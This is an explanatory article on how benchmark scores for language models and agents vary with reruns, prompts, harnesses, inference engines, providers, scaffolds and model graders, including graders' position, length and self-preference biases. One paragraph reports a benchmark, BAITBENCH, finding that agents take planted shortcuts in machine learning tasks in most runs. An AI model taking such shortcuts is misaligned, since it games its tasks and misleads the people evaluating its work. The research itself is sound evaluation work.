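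The standard deviation of 5.4 points is more informative than the 18.9-point range, because a range tends to grow with the number of runs. Among 23 runs, it is typically almost four standard deviations. If two agents both vary this much, the difference between their single runs has a standard deviation of 5.4 × √2, or 7.6 points, so a lead of less than about 15 points could be luck, even on the same tasks. Averaging all 23 runs reduces the standard error of an agent's mean score to about 1.1 points.

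A short calculation shows how much of this variation ordinary chance could explain. Suppose that the 95 tasks are fixed and that luck on one task has no effect on the others. For a given average score, the total varies most if every task has the same chance of success. The standard deviation is then

√(0.694 × 0.306 / 95) = 4.7 points

Real tasks differ in difficulty, which lowers this figure. For example, if the agent always passed 40% of the tasks and always failed 10%, it would need a success rate of about 59% on the rest to reach the same average, and the standard deviation would be 3.6 points.

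The observed 5.4 points is above both figures, so something may have moved many tasks' scores in the same direction within a run. One possible cause is LiveMCPBench's model grader, which writes a new list of criteria for each task in each run and then judges the agent's work against it. If the criteria were stricter throughout one run and more lenient throughout another, the totals would vary more. But a separate request produces each task's criteria, and if their strictness varied independently from task to task, the 4.7 points would already include that effect. A tool that stopped working for a whole run, or a change to the model on the provider's server, could also have affected many tasks together.

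The spread across 23 runs isn't enough to tell whether there was a shared cause. If the true standard deviation were 4.7 points, a measured value of 5.4 or more would still occur about 15% of the time. If it were 3.6, a value that high would be very unlikely. The pass rate of each task across the 23 runs would show which figure is closer to the truth. Vaghasiya and colleagues acknowledge that their totals include variation from both the agent and the grader. Grading the same saved attempts many times would separate the two.

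### Consistency as a result in its own right

Some researchers repeat runs to measure consistency itself. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) ran 15 models five times on each of the 165 tasks in GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and each of the 26 airline tasks in the cleaned set from τ-bench. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could and used the defaults for reasoning models, which don't offer that setting.

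To measure consistency, they took the share of successful attempts at each task, p, and calculated (2p − 1)². This equals 1 if all five attempts succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three do. The measure doesn't reward success, so an agent that always fails counts as perfectly consistent. With so few attempts, it also somewhat overstates consistency. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would average 0.2 instead of 0, because five attempts sometimes agree by luck.

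Consistency was low for all 15 models. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order, and their use of computing resources varied a lot, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can approach a task in more ways. Rabanser and colleagues also combined consistency with other measures, such as whether an agent's stated confidence matched its success rate, into an overall measure of reliability. Across models released over 24 months, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, although accuracy rose substantially. The evidence comes from two benchmarks with one scaffold each, and the newest models date from mid-2026. The group also raised the issue with NIST in a comment from Princeton University, criticizing benchmarks for measuring almost nothing but accuracy.

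More recent models do well, but not perfectly, on easy questions even when they have to answer correctly every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google, contains 136 groups of four similar questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers asked each model every question six times and used the results to estimate the chance that it would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times in a row, which takes 16 correct answers. The five best of the 18 models averaged 86% on this measure.

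| Model | One try | Same question, four tries all correct | Four similar questions, all 16 tries correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |

Randomness explains only part of the fall from the first column to the last. If GPT-6.2 Astra had an independent 97.8% chance of being right on every try, it would get all 16 right only 70% of the time, far below its actual 92.4%. Its score hardly drops when it answers the same question four times, so most of its errors must come from a few questions that it gets wrong every time. Kelly and colleagues found these errors by asking similar questions, and repeating the original question would have missed many of them. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall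 came from questions that a model always failed and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

Requiring 16 correct answers also magnifies the effect of rare events. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer in 1.6% of tries and scored 63.0%. It would have scored 67.4% if refusals and cut-off answers had counted as correct, and the refusals account for most of that difference.

The 86% isn't an error rate for everyday use, because it comes only from questions that at least one model in an earlier group had failed at least once. A single person working without tools got 90.8% on the original question from each group, which is below the best models' scores for one try. Nobody measured how often people would get all 16 right.

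### When the model changes between runs

A run repeats an earlier one only if the model is still the same. Kelly and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash while writing their questions but had to leave it out of the results. By the time they ran the final tests, Google had retired it and requests for it went to Gemini 3.6 Flash. An evaluator who missed the change could have published the new model's score under the old model's name.

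Companies also update models without renaming them. *PromptResponse* (2026) cites research from 2024 that found GPT-4's accuracy changed over time on tasks such as identifying prime numbers. Running the same questions at regular intervals can catch such changes. If scores shift by much more than they vary within a day, the model or the way the provider runs it has probably changed. A smaller change would look like ordinary randomness.

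In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) tried to revisit an earlier study after ten weeks. In that study, eight open models, all accessed through one commercial service, listed the rules and conditions in each written prompt two to five times. Sarkar measured how far each model's lists overlapped by dividing the number of items that appeared in both of two lists by the number that appeared in either. The average overlap ranged from 0.39 for the least consistent model to 0.96 for the most consistent.

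Sarkar finished the measurements on June 11, 2026 and checked the service again on August 17. Four of the eight models were no longer available, nor were 10 of the 15 that the study named in any role. Someone with enough hardware could still run open models elsewhere, but not on the service Sarkar tested. When a proprietary model is withdrawn, there is usually nowhere else to run it.

Sarkar had saved 293 raw outputs, however, and could use them to check the original conclusions. When Sarkar randomly resampled the prompts, the least consistent model stayed last 99% of the time, but the top two each kept their places only 68% of the time. The first-placed model had completed only three prompts. Sarkar had also measured some combinations of model and prompt in more than one session, without recording a rule for which result to use. Two reasonable rules gave different results for four of the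 eight models. Models had listed the same items every time in 27.6% of cases under one rule and 20.5% under the other. Of the seven claims and assumptions Sarkar checked, only the claim that the last-placed model was the least consistent remained well supported.

### Errors that stay the same

Repeating an evaluation shows the effects of whatever changes between runs, such as random draws, batch sizes and the state of outside tools, but it can't reveal an error that is the same every time. In Sarkar's study, for example, Mistral Large 3 gave slightly more consistent output than the much smaller Ministral 3 (0.80 against 0.77), but found only 84% of the items that the prompts explicitly marked, compared with 94% for the smaller model.

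The evaluator's own software can be at fault in the same way. One DeepSeek model failed in all 27 of Sarkar's logged attempts, and an early version of the study concluded that models from two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Zhipu, were inaccessible for this kind of work. The more likely cause was a 60-second limit in Sarkar's program, which recorded any slower answer as a failed connection. Reasoning models can easily take longer than that, and one that Sarkar tested later needed 78 seconds. Another 27 attempts with the same limit would only have made the wrong conclusion look more certain. Sarkar withdrew the claim but couldn't confirm the cause, because the service no longer offered the DeepSeek model.

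## Experiments that change one part of the set-up

Researchers measure how much a score depends on the prompt or the software by changing one part of the set-up, keeping the rest the same and comparing the scores. Repeated runs can't show this, because the prompt and the software stay the same in every run.

### Prompts

Epoch AI ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond with several prompts and temperatures, always at high reasoning effort. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With 198 questions, that difference isn't statistically significant, and scores varied by about as much between runs with the same prompt and temperature. Developers' published GPQA-Diamond scores also match those from independent runs, although the public code libraries all word the prompt differently.

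Prompts mattered far more for older models. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which changes to spacing, capital letters and separators changed accuracy by up to 80 points on some benchmarks. In *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024), shuffling the answer options in MMLU changed the rank of five of the 11 models, including Yi-6B, which moved five places.

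Small models were still sensitive to phrasing in 2025. *Position* (2025) rephrased benchmark questions in natural ways for seven open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, and sampled 20 answers to each question. A new phrasing typically shifted performance by 10 to 50 points, depending on the model and the task. Modern reasoning models may be steadier because they work through a question before they answer, but the studies differ in too many ways to prove this.

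Evaluators also have to compare the effect of a prompt with the differences between models. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, tested 15 models with three prompts, ranging from generic to specific. The typical model's overall score changed by 0.034 across the prompts, while the best and worst models were 0.242 apart. More specific prompts generally gave higher scores.

### Harnesses and scoring methods

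The 2023 dispute over MMLU was about harnesses, which still give different scores for the same model. In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) tested one small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, with three widely used harnesses: EleutherAI's, HELM, and Inspect, from Britain's AI Security Institute. Each harness had the same nominal settings, including temperature zero, no worked examples in the prompt and 300 questions per benchmark. One of the benchmarks was TruthfulQA, which contains questions about common misconceptions.

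| Benchmark | EleutherAI's harness | HELM | Inspect | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 46.0% | 61.7% | 67.7% | 21.7 points |
| BBQ | not included | 91.0% | 68.3% | 22.7 points |

Each package drew its own 300 questions, but random differences between the samples can't explain gaps this large, because the standard error of the difference between two such scores is only 3 or 4 points.

The packages were scoring different things. On TruthfulQA, EleutherAI's harness calculates the probability of each complete answer and picks the most probable one. HELM joins the question and answers into combined texts and ranks those. Inspect labels the answers A, B, C and D and compares only the probabilities of the letters. EleutherAI's harness might pick a false answer simply because it is a familiar phrase. Inspect's prompt shows the model all the answers together and has it choose between them,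 which is a different task, and a model can be good at one and bad at the other.

Li and colleagues don't treat any of the three scores as the correct one. They couldn't tell how much of the gap came from the scoring and how much from the prompt wording, because that would have required rewriting the packages' task definitions. A second laboratory that used the published settings with a different package could get a score that differs from the original by more than 20 points.

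The same team varied the settings within a single harness of their own, using Qwen2.5-7B and two other models of similar size. They took the model's answer either from the text it wrote or from the option to which it gave the highest probability. Switching between the two methods changed Qwen's TruthfulQA score by up to 46.8 points. Across all 48 combinations of prompt, sampling, worked examples and scoring, the score ranged from 14.0% to 69.3%.

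Bugs in the team's own code had a similarly large effect. An audit found eight, including one that cut off long prompts, and fixing them changed some of the 612 results by as much as 51 points.

Larger models' scores varied less between set-ups on some benchmarks, but not on all. Li and colleagues repeated four of the set-ups with a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen. The range of scores across the set-ups shrank from 35 points to 7 on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless requests, but grew from 49 points to 63 on TruthfulQA. A larger version of the Yi model showed the same pattern.

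*There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) tested 12 open models with up to 70 billion parameters on 3,679 multiple-choice questions. It used 26 set-ups that differed in the order of the options, the prompt format and the scoring method. Gemma 4 31B scored from 31% to 89%, depending on the set-up. In a standard set-up, the 12 models answered 75% of the questions correctly on average. They answered 60% correctly under every one of the six option orders, 40% under every prompt format and 31% under every scoring method.

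These last three figures use a harsh standard, because a single unsuitable set-up is enough to fail a question. Parupudi also didn't separate wrong answers from answers that the scoring program couldn't read. Much of the scoring effect comes from two set-ups that rank the options by their probability, a method some evaluators wouldn't use for chat models. But it is the default in widely used evaluation code, and papers often don't report which method they used.

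Epoch AI's stable GPQA-Diamond scores are compatible with these results. Epoch AI varied the prompt and the temperature, while the largest score changes in the other two studies came from changing how the harness determined the answer.

### Inference software

The harness sends its prompts to an inference engine, the program that loads a model and generates its text. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, counted 200 such engines. They tested five open models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, on five engines and compared the results with those from Hugging Face's Transformers library. They kept the hardware, prompts and number format the same, set the temperature to zero, and had each engine process one request at a time so that batching couldn't affect the output.

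The largest gap was 16.6 points, for a small reasoning model from DeepSeek. It scored 78.5% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with Transformers and 61.9% with Ollama, a popular program for running models on personal computers. Two hidden defaults in Ollama explain most of the gap. Ollama penalizes words the model has already used, which is poorly suited to maths solutions that reuse the same numbers. Turning the penalty off raised the score by 11.7 points. Ollama also added an extra start-of-text marker to the prompt, and removing it raised the score by 7.4 points.

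Most gaps were much smaller. On the same maths problems, Qwen3 4B's scores differed by less than 0.4 points between engines. After Pape and colleagues corrected the defaults, there were still rounding differences of the kind that cause variation between runs. These raised some scores and lowered others. On GPQA-Diamond, a single optimization changed the DeepSeek model's score by up to 3.5 points, or seven questions.

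Masoudian and colleagues compared five frameworks in August 2026, using three models with about a billion parameters each, six benchmarks and several kinds of settings. At temperature zero, the framework's effect depended heavily on the model. Ollama changed Llama 3.2 1B's results by 5.5 points on average across the benchmarks' metrics, while no framework changed Gemma 3 1B's by more than 1 point. LangChain, a framework for building applications, changed Llama's results by 4.9 points. It ran the same weights on the same engine, so the difference must have come from how it assembled the prompt.

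The frameworks disagreed more when the researchers kept the default settings. By default, vLLM stops after 16 tokens, while Ollama has no limit. For the same model and benchmark, the variance between frameworks was 0.00190 with default settings and 0.00074 with matched settings at temperature zero. Masoudian and colleagues conclude that about 39% of the variance comes from the frameworks themselves and the rest from random sampling and differing defaults, which evaluators can avoid. The 39% is a share of the variation between frameworks, not of all variation in benchmark scores, and it may differ for larger models.

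Compressing a model usually changes its scores only a little, but occasionally by a lot. In 54 matched tests, Li and colleagues compared models stored with 4 bits per number and with 16 bits. The median change was 1.7 points and the largest was 20.7. The three models ranked in the same order in 17 of 18 comparisons.

Readers often can't tell which engine produced a result. Pape and colleagues identified 9,018 conference papers whose authors ran open language models themselves. Of the 2,257 that came without code, only 36% named the engine.

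### Providers

Evaluators who use a hosted model don't choose its inference software. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different providers and averaged four runs for each. Every model's score varied by provider, some more than others.

Many of the differences came from faults in the service. Besides the empty and cut-off answers described earlier, Epoch AI ran into rate limits, especially on GLM-4.6 requests sent through OpenRouter, which passes requests on to other companies. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B needs more than 32,000 tokens to do the test properly, so Epoch AI had to drop providers that didn't allow that many. Some requests ran past the ten-minute time limit, and occasionally a model repeated the same text until it ran out of tokens. The reasoning setting went missing between OpenRouter and Amazon Bedrock.

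Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and marked those that still failed as wrong, so its comparison measures the reliability of the service as well as the quality of the answers. For its published benchmark results, it normally waits until there are no errors left. Providers served GLM-4.6, which was new at the time, noticeably worse than the more established Qwen3. Companies tend to fix serving bugs over time, but evaluators want to test new models as soon as they come out, when these bugs are most common.

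Even the format of the request can affect scores. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference in τ-bench scores between its own interface and the standard one modelled on OpenAI's.

*Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 services that all offered gpt-oss-120B. Their scores on the 2025 AIME maths competition ranged from 41.5% to 51.0%, a gap of about three of that year's 30 questions. Nineteen identical services could differ by that much through luck, unless each score was an average of many runs.

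Most people use models through chat products instead of the programming interfaces (APIs) that evaluators use. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) compared seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with the closest documented models and found that the scores often didn't carry over. Companies generally don't reveal exactly which model answers in a chat, so some of the differences in scores may come from different models rather than different interfaces.

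### Scaffolds

For agents, the scaffold (often called a harness in papers) can matter more than any of this. Epoch AI reports that switching scaffolds changed SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open Chinese model.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects more examples. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder programming benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standard scaffold called SEAL and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. That 9.5-point difference is larger than the 4.9-point spread among the six leading models when all of them used SEAL. These figures come from Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents and so has an interest in showing that tools matter.

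Zhang and colleagues argue that for long tasks and models of similar ability, the scaffold often affects the score more than the model does. They tested this by running three newer models with three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice for each combination. The minimal scaffold could not retry or recover from errors. The improved one added retries and selected relevant context, and the full one also checked the agent's work and could return to an earlier state.

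| Model | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

The average variance between scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance between models. The ratio depends a lot on what the researchers chose to compare. They picked models close together on a public leaderboard, and scaffolds that ranged from bare to elaborate. Three equally polished scaffolds, or a weaker third model, would have given a much lower ratio. But every model improved at every step, and GLM-5.1's total gain of 13 points is too large to be luck.

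Zhang and colleagues also count six ranking reversals out of a possible nine, but this is weaker evidence. Three of the six depend on margins of half a point, which is one success in 200 attempts. With 100 tasks, a lead of less than about 10 points could easily be due to chance, and no two models differ by more than 5 points under any scaffold.

*Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) looked at a much larger set of results, the public SWE-bench leaderboard. For models that appear with at least two scaffolds, the median gap between the best and worst scaffold was 15.6 points. For scaffolds that appear with several models, the median gap between models was 12.0 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks, depending on which of nine scaffolds it used.

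In five cases, teams had submitted the same scaffold and model more than once, which gives an idea of how much scores change when neither is switched. The median range was 5.4 points. In one case, the scores were 198, 277 and 314 tasks on different dates, probably because the developers had kept improving the scaffold without changing its name. A scaffold's name without its version is therefore not enough to reproduce a result. The leaderboard isn't a controlled experiment, though, because teams chose their own combinations and put different amounts of effort into them.

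*What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compared scaffold swaps with plain reruns under controlled conditions, using seven models. No scaffold was consistently best, and a change that helped one model could hurt another. The paper also cites a comparison in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. A low score may therefore be due only to a badly connected scaffold.

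A few experiments have found little or no effect. *BAITBENCH* (2026) measures how often agents take shortcuts that researchers have planted in machine learning tasks. *BAITBENCH* first ran each model in its own company's scaffold, then reran two of them in a shared one. GPT-5.4's shortcut rate rose from 50.9% to 58.0%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 71.1% to 67.0%. Neither change was statistically significant, but with only about 100 matched runs per model, the experiment could have missed an effect of several percentage points.

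### Whether rankings survive

Many readers care only about which model is better, so it might not matter that scores change if the order stays the same. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt makes a case for rankings in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, which has the same title as his book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025). His main evidence comes from image recognition in the 2010s. Accuracy on one set of images didn't predict accuracy on another, even when the two were similar, but the ranking of models mostly stayed the same. Researchers also built a dataset called ImageNot, which was the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different as possible. They trained the main models of the period on it from scratch, and the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

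Hardt doesn't extend this claim to today's language model leaderboards, for two reasons. First, the image models he compared had all trained on the same data, whereas language models train on different and mostly undisclosed data, so a weaker model may do better because its training prepared it better for the test. Second, leaderboards combine many tasks into one ranking, so adding a weak model can change the order of the top models. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes Hardt as believing that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable.

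Hardt's remedy for unequal practice is to train every model on the same task before testing it. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) did this with a method that needs no separate training data. Model rankings on two maths benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, disagreed before this training but were much more similar afterwards. Equal practice might also reduce the effect of unfamiliar prompt formats, but the experiment didn't test this because it compared benchmarks rather than harnesses.

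SafetyRepro shows how easily a change in set-up can affect how models rank. For each pair of models, Li and colleagues counted the set-ups in which the model that usually lost ranked higher. The table gives the highest share of such set-ups for any pair. A value of 50% would mean that each model ranked higher in half of the set-ups.

| Benchmark | All set-ups | Answer read from text | Answer chosen by probability |
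|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 47.9% | 36.1% | 0% |
| BBQ | 43.8% | 25.0% | 8.3% |
| ToxiGen (hate speech) | 35.4% | 36.1% | 41.7% |
| XSTest | 29.2% | 36.1% | 16.7% |

On XSTest, an evaluator could rank the three models in any of the six possible orders by choosing among reasonable settings. On TruthfulQA, all 12 set-ups that chose the answer by probability gave the same order. Fixing the scoring method can therefore make a ranking stable, but another method may give a different ranking that is just as stable. These counts ignore margins, so a reversal by one question is treated the same as a reversal by 20 points.

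Rankings are most stable when the models' scores are far apart. In 19 of 20 combinations of engine and benchmark, Pape and colleagues' models ranked in the same order as under Transformers. In the exception, two models that had been five questions apart on GPQA-Diamond swapped places and ended up one question apart. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) ranked 13 models on several tests of harmful output. The safest and least safe models mostly kept their positions, while those in the middle changed position. On the German public-sector benchmark, some of the 15 models moved by up to seven places when the prompt changed, but the top and bottom groups stayed separate.

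A model with a large lead in one set-up can still lose in another. In Parupudi's standard set-up, Gemma 4 31B beat Qwen3 14B by 8 points. When the prompt labelled the options with digits instead of letters, Qwen won under all six option orders. Gemma usually won with letters. The margins were often a hundred questions or more in both cases, so these reversals weren't luck. Mixtral 8x7B, 11th of 12 in the standard set-up, came first in one of the two set-ups that ranked options by probability. Such reversals can happen whenever a change affects some models much more than others.

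Parupudi argues that the data don't support the order of neighbouring models on the leaderboard, because they perform almost identically on the questions that both answer consistently in all 26 set-ups. Parupudi doesn't claim that the models are equally capable. The argument is weak because two models can differ on such a question only if one always gets it right and the other always gets it wrong, and a model rarely gets the same question wrong in all 26 set-ups. Gemma 4 31B, for example, did so on only about 2% of the questions. Even models that differ in ability would therefore nearly tie on this measure.

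Hardy and colleagues found that the effect of an agent's scaffold on model rankings depends on the benchmark. Models ranked similarly across scaffolds on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers (agreement of 0.85 out of 1), but not on Online-Mind2Web, which tests web browsing (0.15). The second figure is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from almost zero to 0.58. They also found that a new scaffold can change which tasks an agent solves without raising its total score.

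### What single changes miss

Changing one part at a time measures each part's effect with the others at their starting values. It can't show interactions, in which the effect of one choice depends on another. Ollama's repetition penalty lowered the DeepSeek model's score on school maths by 11.7 points but didn't change Qwen3 4B's total, so an engineer who checked only Qwen would have concluded that the penalty was harmless. The DeepSeek model's gains from the two corrections add up to 19 points, more than the original gap of 16.6, so the two gains probably overlap.

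Zhang and colleagues' table gives another example. An evaluator might first compare the models with the minimal scaffold and pick GPT-5.4, then compare scaffolds using only GPT-5.4 and pick the full one. The result would be 63.5%. The best combination in the table is GLM-5.1 with the full scaffold, at 65.5%, but this procedure would never test it. (The 2-point difference is too small to matter here, but the same thing can happen with larger ones.)

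In the SafetyRepro results where the harness read the answer from the model's text, interactions accounted for 41% to 54% of the variance. The identity of the model, averaged over all settings, accounted for only 2% to 25%. The exact shares would differ for other models and settings, but on these benchmarks, which model is better often depends on the set-up.

The number of runs needed to test every combination grows quickly. If five parts of a set-up each have three options, changing one part at a time takes 11 runs per model, while testing all the combinations takes 243. Varying token and step budgets adds more runs. Zhang and colleagues propose a minimum of two models with two scaffolds each, which is enough to detect an interaction between those particular choices. Li and colleagues needed 1,764 runs for three small models on five benchmarks, and their main experiment still covered only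 one harness and one level of compression.

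## Experiments on language models as graders

The experiments described so far changed how a model produced its answers. A score can also change when a different grader marks the same answers.

### How a model grader works

A simple program can't judge whether a reply to someone with depression is empathetic. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words an output shares with a reference text. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) explains that these metrics often miss coherence, accuracy and relevance. Human experts can judge these qualities, but they are slow and expensive. For example, *Performance of LLMs on Stochastic Modeling Operations Research Problems* (2025) used GPT-4o to mark solutions to probability problems because the budget was too small to hire qualified people.

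MentalChat16K, a counselling benchmark that Xu, Orzechowski and colleagues (2025), in *MentalChat16K*, introduced, shows how a model grader usually works:

1. The model under test answers 200 questions from Reddit and a mental health forum.
2. The evaluator puts each question and answer into a prompt with a rubric. The rubric has seven criteria, such as active listening and empathy, and describes each mark from 1 to 10.
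3. The grader writes a short explanation and a mark for each criterion.
4. A program extracts the marks from the text and averages them over the 200 questions.

Other evaluators show the grader two answers and ask which is better. A model's score is then the share of comparisons it wins.

### When a grader is withdrawn

Xu and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini Pro 1.0 as graders. Neither model was available when Sprigler, Zhao and Ding (2026) tried to reproduce the results in *CARE-MH*, so they used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro instead. Scores fell on nearly all criteria. The table gives averages for the ten models that appear in both sets of results.

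| Criterion | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Pro 1.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active listening | 6.0 | 4.9 | 7.2 | 4.3 |
| Empathy | 6.6 | 4.9 | 7.3 | 4.7 |
| Safety | 6.3 | 5.8 | 7.1 | 5.0 |
| Open-mindedness | 7.5 | 7.0 | 7.5 | 7.6 |

Sprigler and colleagues describe the answers as identical to the originals, but they also mention that six of the 2,000 answers for this benchmark could not be generated properly, which suggests that the ten models wrote new ones. Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct's results also suggest this. It had the lowest active listening score under the old Gemini grader and the second highest under the new one, while the other nine models' scores all fell. Human raters had also ranked its original answers last among the ten, so its new answers may have been better. The other nine models' scores fell under both new graders, probably because those graders are stricter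 rather than because the answers were new.

Another part of the study avoids this problem by having eight graders mark the same answers to 100 questions from a second benchmark, CounselBench. The average overall mark for answers written by people ranged from 3.18 out of 5 with GPT-5 to 4.57 with Llama 3.1, but all eight graders ranked the human answers below those of the three AI models. On a third benchmark, MentalBench, the original GPT-4o grader was still available, and its new marks nearly matched the old ones when the tested models hadn't changed either.

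Student essays don't change between gradings, so they give the clearest evidence of how changing the grader affects marks. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models mark 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school exam on a scale of 0 to 1,000, and 11 of them mark 1,400 English essays. The average Portuguese mark changed in all five comparisons between an older and a newer model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 133 points less on average than Claude Sonnet 4.5, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite gave 125 points more than Nova Lite. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would see a large drop in marks even if its students wrote as well as before.

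A benchmark that depends on a hosted grader will therefore stop producing comparable scores when the provider retires that grader. Its maintainers can prepare by saving the answers and having the old and new graders mark the same ones while both are available. In Sunkavalli's tests, 20 essays were usually enough to detect four of the five changes, but the smallest change, 19 points, took about 100. If the old grader is no longer available, human marks can link the old and new scores. Calibrating each version on 100 human-marked essays reduced the false 133-point decline to almost zero on average. But a single correction may not suit every criterion, since switching Gemini graders in the table above lowered active listening by 2.9 points and left open-mindedness almost unchanged.

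An open model is another option, because the maintainers can keep a copy of it. They would also have to keep the inference software and its settings.

### Agreement with human experts

Evaluators often check a grader by correlating its marks with human ones, but correlation doesn't measure how strict the grader is. On the Portuguese essays, all 12 of Sunkavalli's graders had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56 with the human marks, but the most lenient averaged 30 points above those marks and the strictest 189 points below. The human marks came from practice websites and may be unreliable, but that doesn't affect the 219-point gap between the graders. On the English essays, two trained people differed by about 1% of the scale on average, while the gap between the most lenient and strictest models was 15% to 33%.

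Strictness matters most when there is a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600 points, Nova Lite failed 56% of all the Portuguese essays even though the human marks would have passed them. Calibrating it on 100 essays reduced this to 10%, but it then passed another 16% that should have failed.

Agreement can also depend on who wrote the answer. *BenGER* (2026) compared model and human marks for solutions to German legal cases. The correlation between their marks for whether the result was correct was 0.76 on solutions written by people and 0.62 on solutions written by language models. GPT-5.4-mini passed a statistical test of whether it could replace an expert when grading the human solutions, but failed it when grading the models' solutions. A grader that works well on students' exams may therefore be less reliable for evaluating AI.

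### Position and length

A grader that compares two answers should prefer the same one whichever comes first. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) tested 12 graders with both orders. On average, they kept their verdicts only 65% of the time. They chose the first position both times in 15.0% of comparisons and the second position both times in 4.2%. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) gave four graders 1,200 pairs each and didn't allow ties. Swapping the order reversed 24% of GPT-OSS-120B's verdicts and 53% of DeepSeek-V3.1's.

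Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, measured how often graders reversed their verdicts when the order of the answers was swapped. The rate was 55% across four older families of open models and 79% for one of them, Gemma 2. Indecision alone can't explain a rate well above 50%, because a grader that tossed a coin each time would reverse half its verdicts. Gemma 2's verdicts often depended more on the order of the answers than on their content.

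Stronger graders are less affected. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that reversals fell from 32% for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 12–15% for MiniMax's much larger models. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) also found little effect of position or length on the strongest of its 15 graders.

Graders tend to prefer longer answers, but so do people, and longer answers often contain more useful information. In the same comparisons, the *PRIMEAPE* graders chose the longer answer 64.9% of the time and people chose it 60.2% of the time. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separated length from content by comparing answers with expanded versions of the same answers. Two Gemini models and a Llama model favoured the longer version, Claude slightly favoured the shorter one, and GPT-4o was close to neutral, so a correction for length that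 suits Gemini could make Claude's verdicts worse. All of these models usually preferred a complete answer to one cut short.

### Preference for a model's own answers

*PRIMEAPE* tested 12 pairings of a grader with a model it might favour and found a preference of 5 to 11 percentage points in nine of them. The pattern was irregular. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers by 10 points but disfavoured those of an older GPT-4 by 7, and Llama 3.3 70B slightly disfavoured its own.

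A strong model that grades answers might prefer its own because they are better. To account for this, Awuni and colleagues used 9,312 judgments to compare how different graders treated the same model's answers. Graders gave models from their own family 6.7 points more support than other graders did. A simpler method, which compares a grader's support for its own family with its support for other families, made Qwen look biased by 16 points and Yi unbiased. Most of that difference came from the quality of Qwen's and Yi's answers. Comparing across graders gave both a bias of 7.6 points.

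Text from the grader's own model family was also more predictable to the grader, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated preference by 61%. Graders may prefer such text partly because it is more predictable, although the adjustment doesn't prove this.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that most apparent self-preference comes from uncertainty. A model that couldn't answer a question may also struggle to tell a right answer from a wrong one, so it will sometimes choose its own wrong answer by chance. The researchers replaced the grader's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and checked whether the grader chose it as often. When they reproduced four earlier studies in this way, uncertainty explained 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average, and half of the results were no longer statistically significant. Some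 graders still favoured their own answers, including Gemma 2 9B, which did so by 23 points on one benchmark.

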